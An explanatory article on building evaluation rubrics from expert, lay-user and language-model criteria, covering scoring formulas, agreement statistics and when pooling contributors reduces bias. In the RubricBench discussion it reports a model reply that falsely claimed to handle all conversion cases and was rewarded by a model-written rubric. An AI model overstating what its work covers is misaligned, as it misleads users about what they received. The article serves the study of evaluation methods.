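# Combining human and model-generated criteria in evaluation rubrics

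## Rubrics, criteria and the bias of whoever writes them

An evaluation rubric is a list of criteria for scoring work that has no single correct answer, such as an essay, a reply to a patient or a change to a computer program. Each criterion states one requirement and usually has a weight that reflects its importance. A person or a language model checks the work against each criterion, and the results add up to a score. Whoever writes the criteria decides what counts as good work, so the rubric reflects their preferences and blind spots. One remedy is to merge criteria from several people and several models, in the hope that their individual biases cancel out.

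Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers use rubrics with language models. It requires a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and checkable one at a time. A bare mark of seven out of ten has none of these properties.

Rubrics spread rapidly in 2025 and 2026, largely because of their use in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can set the reward by checking whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, but medical advice has no such check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a model to write a separate rubric for each training question and gave those criteria to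 a judge to set the reward. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all major Chinese models, also describe rubric-like criteria, though often without much detail.

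Expert-written criteria are expensive. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. That cost is the main reason developers now let models write criteria, so what a model tends to include or leave out matters much more than it used to.

### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total positive weight on the list:

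score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ max(wᵢ, 0)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Rubricon*, a system that drafts and refines rubrics automatically. They label each criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1.

Suppose a patient writes that a biopsy came back inconclusive and asks what that means. A pathologist proposes three criteria for a good reply: it says that a repeat biopsy may be needed (weight 5), gives a reason why a sample can be inconclusive, such as too little tissue (weight 3), and warns that the result is not an all-clear (weight 1). A reply that meets only the first and third criteria scores (5 + 1) / 9 = 0.67.

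Some rubrics also have negative weights, for things a reply should not do. If "tells the patient that they have cancer" is added with a weight of −5, a reply that also makes this mistake drops to (5 + 1 − 5) / 9 = 0.11. The negative weight stays out of the denominator, so a faultless reply still scores 1. Enough penalties would push the total below zero, but *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, sets negative scores to 0. If a rubric has only penalties, *Autorubric* starts at 1 and subtracts them.

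In the version behind the 31% figure, Gunjal and colleagues had the judge read the whole list of criteria, with their importance labels, and give a single rating. This version did better overall than their weighted sum, but its score is harder to trace back to individual criteria.

### Three lists for one question

A contributor is a person or model that proposes criteria. Suppose two more contributors, a language model and someone who once waited for such a result, each write a list of criteria for the biopsy question. The lists, invented here for illustration, will be used to score two replies. The long reply uses headings, covers repeat biopsies and ends with a question to ask the doctor, but leaves terms like "atypia" unexplained. The short reply opens by saying that the result is not a diagnosis of cancer, attributes it to a small sample, and adds a kind word about the waiting. Both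 tell the patient to talk to their doctor.

| Contributor | Criterion | Weight | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist | Says that a repeat biopsy may be needed | 5 | yes | no |
| Pathologist | Gives a reason for an inconclusive sample | 3 | no | yes |
| Pathologist | Warns that the result is not an all-clear | 1 | yes | no |
| Former patient | Opens by saying this is not a diagnosis of cancer | 5 | no | yes |
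| Former patient | Leaves no medical term unexplained | 3 | no | yes |
| Former patient | Suggests a question for the doctor | 1 | yes | no |
| Model | Advises discussing next steps with a doctor | 5 | yes | yes |
| Model | Uses headings | 3 | yes | no |
| Model | Expresses sympathy | 1 | no | yes |

The long reply scores higher on the pathologist's list, 0.67 to 0.33, but lower on the former patient's list, 0.11 to 0.89. On the model's list it scores higher again, 0.89 to 0.67, because of the headings.

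Each list is defensible, but only the model gives three points for headings, and only the former patient cares so much about the opening sentence. An idiosyncratic bias is a leaning like these, which only one contributor has, in how criteria are chosen, worded or weighted. A shared bias is a leaning that many contributors have. For example, all three contributors here failed to give credit for asking which organ the sample came from, although the next step depends on it.

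Combining the nine criteria produces a pooled rubric, one built from more than one contributor's criteria. It is also a mixed rubric, because both people and a model supplied the criteria. The short reply wins by 17/27 to 15/27 (0.63 to 0.56), even though the long reply scored higher on two of the three lists. The headings now account for 3 of 27 points instead of 3 of 9. The question about the organ is still missing, and adding more contributors who overlook it would not supply it.

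Human-written and model-written rubrics can rank the same replies in opposite order. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required a reply to notice the gap and ask for the rate, so it ranked a reply that asked above one that assumed 3% and calculated the savings. The model-written rubric, which checked the arithmetic, reversed that order.

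### Writing criteria and applying them

Contributors write the criteria and judges apply them, but people often confuse the two jobs. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compares the arrangement to an exam in which the response is the examinee, the rubric is the test paper and the judge is the marker. Replacing the judge does not fix badly chosen criteria.

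So a panel of judges does not correct a one-sided list. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit can send every criterion to several models and take a majority vote, which helps when single verdicts are erratic. But if the panel is given the model's biopsy list, its members will agree that the long reply has headings, and the headings will still earn three points.

Pooling contributors does not correct a biased judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. The judge was lenient, crediting 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Judges also depart from the wording of a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a case in which an answer described filters for copied public code, but the judge failed it for not calling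 the filter a necessary measure.

Zhang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed only the origin of the rubric, on 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer 58.0% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself and 85.3% of the time with human-written ones. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, many with a worse answer that looks more polished, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use. The judge was responsible for some of the errors that remained with human-written rubrics, about 15% of cases. In one case it noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then preferred that answer anyway for its explanation.

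In the other experiment, from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a rubric for each programming task and another judged the proposed code changes. When the judge scored the same change five times with the same rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. When the first model wrote three new rubrics for the same task from the same instructions, the standard deviation was 0.081, about four times as large, though this includes some noise from judging. The content of a rubric drafted once by one model therefore depends partly on chance, separately from any consistent bias. Gerek and colleagues compare raw scores only between changes judged with the same rubric.

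### Coverage and discrimination

Coverage is the share of important requirements that a rubric includes. A judge who sticks to the rubric cannot penalise failures on requirements it omits. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a factual error goes unpunished because the essential criteria are missing. Nobody has the complete set of requirements for an open-ended task, so researchers measure coverage against a reference list. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of items on a human-written rubric that have at least one match on the generated one, so three matched items out of five give a coverage of 0.6. The weakness of this measure is that omitting a requirement does not lower the generated rubric's score if the reference writers forgot it too.

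Discrimination is how well the scores separate better answers from worse ones. The most heavily weighted item on the model's biopsy list, advice to see a doctor, doesn't separate the two replies because both meet it. Tkachenko and colleagues estimate the value of a criterion by collecting answers from a stronger and a weaker model and subtracting the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. If 80% of the stronger model's answers meet the criterion and 30% of the weaker model's do, the difference is 0.5. A difference of zero means the criterion doesn't separate the two models. They delete a criterion when the difference falls below −0.10, since it then rewards the weaker model.

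An important criterion can still be poor at separating good work from bad. Gerek and colleagues calculated how often a code change that passed its tests outscored one that failed, where 0.5 is chance. The full rubrics reached 0.83, but the criteria against collateral damage, such as weakened tests or needless new dependencies, reached only 0.58 on their own, because a change can avoid such damage and still not fix the bug.

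### Reliability, and how to measure agreement

Reliability is how consistent scores remain when the judge or the occasion of judging changes. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics, separately estimates the error from each of several sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) lists raters, test items and testing occasions among these sources.

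The simplest check is to count how often two judges give the same verdict, but judges can agree by luck. If each of them marks a criterion as met 95% of the time, at random, they will agree on about 90% of answers without having read any (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example with two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart-rate traces into normal and abnormal:

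| | Second doctor: abnormal | Second doctor: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First doctor: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The doctors agree on 17 of 20 traces, so pₒ is 0.85. The first calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the second 45%, so pₑ is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. The same calculation works for two judges applying a criterion, with "met" and "not met" replacing "abnormal" and "normal".

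Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score substantially. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge the output of three AI research systems against 931 expert-written criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 54%. The choice of judge also affected the conclusion. Both models put Gemini's system ahead of OpenAI's, but the lead was statistically significant only under Claude Sonnet 4.5, not under Gemini 3 Flash.

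Researchers compare whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for unrelated ones.

### Validity

Validity is how well the scores measure the intended quality, and a rubric can be reliable without being valid. Any two judges can agree on whether a reply has headings, so a rubric made up of such items would give very consistent scores but be a poor measure of whether the patient got good advice.

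Reliability figures don't show whether a judge is right, though they are easy to misread that way. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently a set of yes/no items ranks the answers, and got 0.522 for the lenient judge's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the error rate held at that level, making the answers differ more in quality was enough to raise the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

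Evidence of validity has to come from outside the rubric. Gerek and colleagues had software tests to compare with, but even those are fallible. Their paper cites an OpenAI audit of 138 especially hard tasks from the same benchmark, which found material faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%. For tasks without such tests, such as writing a reply about a biopsy, Tkachenko and colleagues rank a set of answers with the generated rubric and again with one written by experts, then report the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A high correlation means that the generated rubric agrees with the experts, including on anything they all got wrong.

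## How criteria from experts, lay users and language models differ

Combining criteria from different contributors is worthwhile only if they propose different ones. If dietitians, their clients and language models all wrote much the same list, a developer could save money by using the model's alone. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences by giving the same tasks to domain experts, lay users and language models.

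### The same tasks for three source types

The tasks were requests to a chatbot, three about nutrition and three about school mathematics. In nutrition, someone trying to control their blood sugar asks whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal is a good choice, a woman with Crohn's disease asks what to eat, and a 230-pound man wants to lose weight and gain muscle. In mathematics, one student is stuck on an equation with fractions and asks for hints but not the answer, another wants feedback on a wrong solution to a problem about two cars, and a third doesn't know when or why to use the quadratic formula.

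The experts were five registered dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The ten lay users, five per field, had received help from a nutrition service, a tutor or a teaching assistant. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The participants and models all wrote criteria in two rounds. The first round provided only the request. The second added three chatbot answers to it and allowed them to revise their criteria or add new ones. Three researchers then sorted all the criteria by topic.

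Experts drew on knowledge that was not in the request. For the cereal question, one dietitian wanted the reply to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Another ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting for the man who wanted to lose weight. Dietitians also wanted the chatbot to find out about a person's dietary history and preferences before giving advice.

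An expert's criterion can still be wrong, or at least incomplete. In the car problem, two cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour, and the student has to find where they meet. The student wrote 40t = 60t. One teacher's criterion required the reply to tell the student that they had divided when they should have subtracted. But the main mistake is the equation, which should be 40t + 60t = 120. A reply could meet this criterion and leave the student with the wrong equation.

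Lay users asked for what they would need themselves. One wanted a list of every ingredient in a cereal, and another wanted a basic definition of Crohn's disease. Lay users also cared about cost, plain language and layout, including headings and bullet points.

The models' criteria stayed close to the wording of the request. One criterion for the Crohn's question was that the reply should give clear, actionable dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with the disease. This criterion repeats the request and leaves the judge to work out what good advice would be.

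The table shows the average number of criteria per contributor on some of the topics, in the first round and then the second.

| Topic | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: dietary information | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 | 10.0 → 6.4 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Nutrition: understandable output | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
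| Mathematics: concepts | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 4.2 → 2.2 |
| Mathematics: giving reasons | 5.6 → 4.6 | 5.6 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 4.2 |
| Mathematics: visual formatting | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |

The row on follow-up questions is probably the most informative. None of the five models wrote a nutrition criterion that required the chatbot to ask for more information about the user. The model-written rubric for the savings question also lacked such a criterion, even though the user gave no interest rate. On other topics, the counts can be misleading. The models wrote about five times as many criteria on mathematical concepts as the teachers did in the first round, but many of the models' criteria were as general as "correctly states the quadratic formula".

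Some criteria contradict each other. After reading the answers, one dietitian wanted the reply to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model-generated criterion required it to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index. For the student who had asked for hints, a teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first step, while a model-generated criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. Anyone who merges these lists has to choose between the conflicting criteria, because no reply can satisfy both.

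The study included only five experts and five lay users in each field. Szymanski and colleagues did not score any answers with the criteria, so they can't say which type of source gives better scores. The models date from 2024 or earlier. They also had less guidance than the people, because an interviewer prompted people to think about what a reply should include, while each model got a short instruction to produce one-sentence, true-or-false statements. Better prompts would probably have produced more specific criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026), for example, retrieves human-written rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model, which brings the model's rubrics closer to human ones.

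### Criteria drift

No expert wrote a criterion about formatting in the first round, but formatting came up in both fields in the second. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe this kind of change, which they named criteria drift, in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched people use EvalGen, a tool in which a user and a model develop evaluation criteria together. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad answer. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every entity in an answer to be a proper noun, but relaxed this to "most" after seeing how much the answers varied. Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade answers but also need to grade answers to discover their criteria.

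Szymanski and colleagues found the same drift, but people and models changed their criteria in different ways. People reacted to what was wrong or missing. One dietitian added a criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended diets she considered harmful. A lay user asked for a calorie threshold that the answers had left out. The models mostly turned what they had just read into criteria. After an answer mentioned a cereal's sugar content, one model added a criterion requiring answers to identify that brand's high sugar content. If the sample answers contain a mistake, criteria written this way may reward it.

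In the second round, after all three groups had read the same three answers, their criteria became more alike. Experts and models began to ask for the lists and clear structure that lay users had wanted from the start. One dietitian asked for a verdict right away after reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice. Some of this agreement came from the shared answers, so it is weaker evidence that a criterion matters than agreement between people who have seen only the request.

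Szymanski and colleagues describe the number of criteria as similar in the two rounds. In mathematics, however, the sum of the averages for all topics fell from 25.8 to 17.6 per model and rose from 14.4 to 17.4 per teacher.

Standards also shift over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on pairs of answers from models that had not changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the monthly change on pairs that did not involve the model reduced this to 0.19 points, so nearly all of the drift was common to the voters. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) makes a similar correction by having scientists rate a control idea in both waves of the study and subtracting any change in that rating from their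 later ratings of AI-generated ideas. Both papers concern overall judgements, but a written rubric probably becomes outdated in the same way, and criteria collected a year apart may reflect different standards.

### How much experts disagree

Experts also differ among themselves, even when a task asks for all the facts and so leaves little room for opinion about what to include. In *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), two clinicians listened to the same ten mock consultations and separately listed every fact discussed. The second clinician listed 93.7% of the first's items, but the first listed only 78.3% of the second's, apparently because the second added more detail.

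Clinicians disagreed more about importance. In a later step, three clinicians used checklists like these to review computer-generated notes. Savkov and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. Alpha was 0.74 for whether a checklist item appeared in the note and 0.52 for how important the items in the note were. Experts who agree on a criterion may therefore still weight it differently.

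Experts' rubrics can also rank the same work differently. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used rubrics written by clinicians and by OpenAI's o3 model to rank the same ten outputs for each case from a system that writes medical notes. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician and the model. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two clinicians' rubrics disagree about which output is better in a quarter of pairs.

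In the last three experiments the order reversed, with agreement of 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and the model. By then the notes had improved and their scores were closer together, which makes any two rankings less likely to agree. The model's agreement with clinicians rose anyway, so its rubrics had also improved. At least on this task, the model's rubrics ended up agreeing with a clinician's as well as another clinician's did.

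### How much models disagree

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked five models to write evaluation criteria for four kinds of text: chatbot replies, casual dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model received three versions of the prompt for each kind of text, which produced 60 lists with 356 criteria in total.

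The models' lists have a large common core. Relevance appears 55 times, and seven names (relevance, coherence, accuracy, engagement, clarity, conciseness and completeness) account for 224 of the 356 criteria. Outside this core, the lists vary widely, and 41 names occur only once. Some differences are only in wording, such as "grammatical accuracy" and "grammatical correctness", but others are substantive. When the prompt for casual dialogue included examples, GPT-4o proposed humour and politeness, Qwen proposed empathy and knowledge, and Mixtral proposed that the speaker stay in character. Pooling the lists would dilute these idiosyncratic choices, but it may not correct omissions that the models share, since five models that all start with relevance and coherence may also all leave out the same things.

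Siro and colleagues then had the models score texts with the criteria. To test consistency, they had each model use its own criteria twice, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without. The paper describes agreement between the two runs as typically 70 to 90%, but in its detailed results, agreement across the 20 combinations of model and dataset ranged from 41 to 92% and averaged 69%. Only 11 combinations reached 70%. The average with human-written criteria was 71%, so these results don't support the paper's suggestion that models understand their own criteria better than human ones.

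Agreement between models, measured by the intraclass correlation, depended heavily on the kind of text. This correlation is near 1 when score differences come almost entirely from the texts and near 0 when they come from the judges or from chance.

| Criteria written by | Casual dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
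| People | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.31 |

Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", but the names of the criteria are better evidence of idiosyncratic bias than the scores are. On biomedical summaries, the models' scores hardly agreed when they applied criteria written by Llama or GPT-4o, but they agreed little better on the human-written criteria. Much of the problem is therefore probably that these models, all from 2024, could not judge biomedical summaries reliably. In casual dialogue, their scores agreed about as well on Llama's criteria as on human ones.

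Some of the variation between models is also chance, like the variation among the three rubrics that Gerek and colleagues generated for each programming task. The three sets of rubrics had similar lengths, and the average share of weight on each broad category differed by at most 0.005. They were also similar in their average ability to separate passing code from failing code, but this ability varied more on individual tasks, with correlations of only 0.58 to 0.74 between sets. A developer who compares one list of criteria from each of two models may mistake this kind of noise for a consistent difference between the models.

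### Do weak criteria explain the gap?

These differences matter most if they change which answer a judge picks. Zhang and colleagues had seven models judge their 1,147 pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with a human-written one. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the answer people preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
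|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Apart from DeepSeek, the models gained only 2 to 7 points from writing their own rubric. Switching to a human-written rubric added another 22 to 28 points. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, which is possible because the worse answer in these pairs often looks more polished.

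Better criteria raised the judges' accuracy sharply, which suggests that the main problem was the models' criteria rather than how the judges applied them.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by also replacing the judge. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two people and Gemini judged the answers with each kind of rubric.

| Judge | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
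| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People did 31 points worse with Gemini's rubric than with the human one, and Gemini did 29 points worse. Replacing people with Gemini as the judge lowered performance by only 7 to 9 points. With 100 pairs, each figure could easily be off by several points, so the difference between judges is uncertain, but the difference between rubrics is much too large to be chance.

Length does not explain why the models' rubrics performed worse than human criteria. Giving Gemini 3 Flash more of its own sampled rubrics left its accuracy at around 57%. With two randomly chosen human criteria per question it reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

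As in the nutrition study, the models took requests at face value when writing criteria. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to the MongoDB format in "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric required the reply to admit this and state which cases it covered. The model-written rubric treated the request as achievable and required a particular software library the user had not mentioned, so it favoured a reply that falsely claimed to handle everything. The effect was largest on safety questions, where a good reply often has to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in only 25.3% of those pairs of replies when using rubrics it wrote itself, compared with 91.3% when using human-written ones.

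Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists directly and found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria. Of the generated criteria, 54 to 76% had no match on the human list. Other papers report far more overlap. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), 77% of the model-written items that had not harmed the evaluation overlapped with human-written checklists. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how strictly each paper defines a match. Zhang and colleagues counted two criteria as equivalent only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so "is the explanation detailed?" does not match "does it mention this concept?". *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edits an answer so that it passes or fails one criterion, then checks which verdicts on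 the other rubric change too, instead of comparing wording.

The gap may not be entirely a difference between people and models, because the models wrote their rubrics from a prompt alone and newer methods do better. Across five benchmarks, scores from the rubrics of Tkachenko and colleagues aligned 9% more closely with expert-written rubrics than scores from the best rival method. Weak criteria may also matter less when ranking whole systems over many questions. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, model-written rubrics raised average scores by 17.9 points but left the ranking of 22 models largely unchanged.

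The human rubrics also had the advantage of being pooled and edited, while the model rubrics came unedited from a single model. Two annotators independently drafted each human rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria that had consensus and removing any that were subjective or unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well one annotator's first draft would have done, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the merging rather than from human authorship.

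## When pooling contributors reduces bias and when it does not

The argument for pooling is that contributors make different mistakes, so an average of their weights should be closer to the right weight than a typical contributor's, and a combined list of criteria should have fewer gaps. Both claims depend on assumptions that real contributors only partly meet.

Pooling lists is a form of averaging. In the biopsy example, the share of points for headings fell from one third on the model's list to one ninth in the pooled rubric, which is the average of one third, zero and zero. A contributor's error on a criterion is the weight they give it minus the right weight. Leaving the criterion out counts as a weight of zero. Nobody knows the right weight in practice, but assuming one exists makes it possible to work out when averaging helps.

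### The error of an average

The theory comes partly from machine learning. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied committees of neural networks that each predict a number. The squared error of the committee's average equals the members' average squared error minus their "ambiguity", which is how much their predictions vary around that average. Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, calls the same identity the diversity prediction theorem:

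(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the right value, sᵢ is the value contributor i gives, and c is the average of the n values. Suppose the right weight for "says that a repeat biopsy may be needed" is 4, and three contributors give it 5, 3 and 1. Their average is 3, so the pooled squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. The weights differ from their average by 2, 0 and −2, so the diversity term is 2.67. Subtracting this from 3.67 gives the pooled squared error of 1.

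The pooled weight beats the average contributor but only ties with the best two. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an average beats its typical member whenever there is any disagreement, but argues against treating this as a reason to defer to the majority.

In *Making the Difference*, Page goes further and treats diversity as equally important as accuracy. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises this reading of the theorem because ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. For example, if a fourth contributor leaves out the repeat biopsy, the diversity term rises from 2.67 to 3.69, but the average error rises more, from 3.67 to 6.75, so the pooled error triples to 3.06.

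Page also gives a version for the error to expect over many judgements:

E[(c − θ)²] = B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) Cov

B is the contributors' average bias, Var is the average variance of their errors, and Cov is the average covariance between two contributors' errors. Cov is positive when contributors tend to err in the same direction on the same criteria. Adding similar contributors shrinks only the variance term and does not change the bias.

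### How correlation limits the gain

Suppose all contributors have the same error variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. Their covariance is then rσ², and the last two terms of Page's formula add up to

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The fraction is the share of one contributor's variance that remains after averaging. With five contributors, a fifth of it remains if r is 0, and all of it remains if r is 1, because the five are then effectively one contributor. As n grows, the fraction approaches r and never falls below it.

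The table uses illustrative correlations of 0.2 between two people, 0.6 between two models and 0.1 between a person and a model. For a mixed panel, the remaining share is the average correlation over all ordered pairs, including each contributor's correlation of 1 with itself. For three people and three models, that is (6 + 6 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.6 + 18 × 0.1) / 36 = 0.35.

| Panel | Share of one contributor's variance that remains |
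|---|---|
| 6 models | 0.67 |
| 1 person and 1 model | 0.55 |
| 3 people | 0.47 |
| 3 people and 1 model | 0.36 |
| 3 people and 3 models | 0.35 |
| 3 people and 6 models | 0.39 |
| 6 people | 0.33 |
| 20 people | 0.24 |
| 20 people and 3 models | 0.22 |

Adding models helps most when there are few human contributors. Adding three models to three people lowers the remaining variance from 0.47 to 0.35, almost as much as adding three more people would. Adding the same models to twenty people lowers it only from 0.24 to 0.22.

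Most of the benefit comes from the first model. Adding six models to three people leaves more variance than adding one, because with equal weights the models outnumber the people and repeat each other's errors. Weights that account for correlation can avoid this. With models alone, the variance never falls below 0.60 however many are used, so under these assumptions one person and one model together do better than a hundred models.

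The result depends heavily on the correlation between people and models. If that correlation were 0.33 instead of 0.1, adding three models to three people would not improve the average, and a higher correlation would make it worse.

### How correlated are models?

Most measurements come from models that answer questions or judge answers, so they are only a rough guide to how models write criteria. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

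Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. This task is more like setting a weight because the answer is a matter of degree. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, which is probably too high because the researchers calculated every model's error by subtracting the same human rating. If that rating is off, all the models appear to err together. If the human rating were as noisy as the models' ratings, two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

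More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity with a statistic that works like kappa but also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. It corrects for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though they compared only models from different developers.

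The variance formula also gives a panel's effective size, which is the equivalent number of independent members. It equals n / (1 + (n − 1)r), the reciprocal of the remaining share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives an effective size of 2.2. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies.

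Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across three datasets. That implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, below the 0.2 in the table. But the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so mistakes that most people made were not counted. The true correlation between people is therefore probably higher.

Newer models' errors have not become more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, close to the illustrative 0.6. On the first dataset, the error correlation between a leading commercial model and a small open-weight model (one anyone can download) was only 0.07.

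### Do models also propose the same ideas?

Writing criteria is more like brainstorming than answering multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the researchers warn that combining models may add little diversity.

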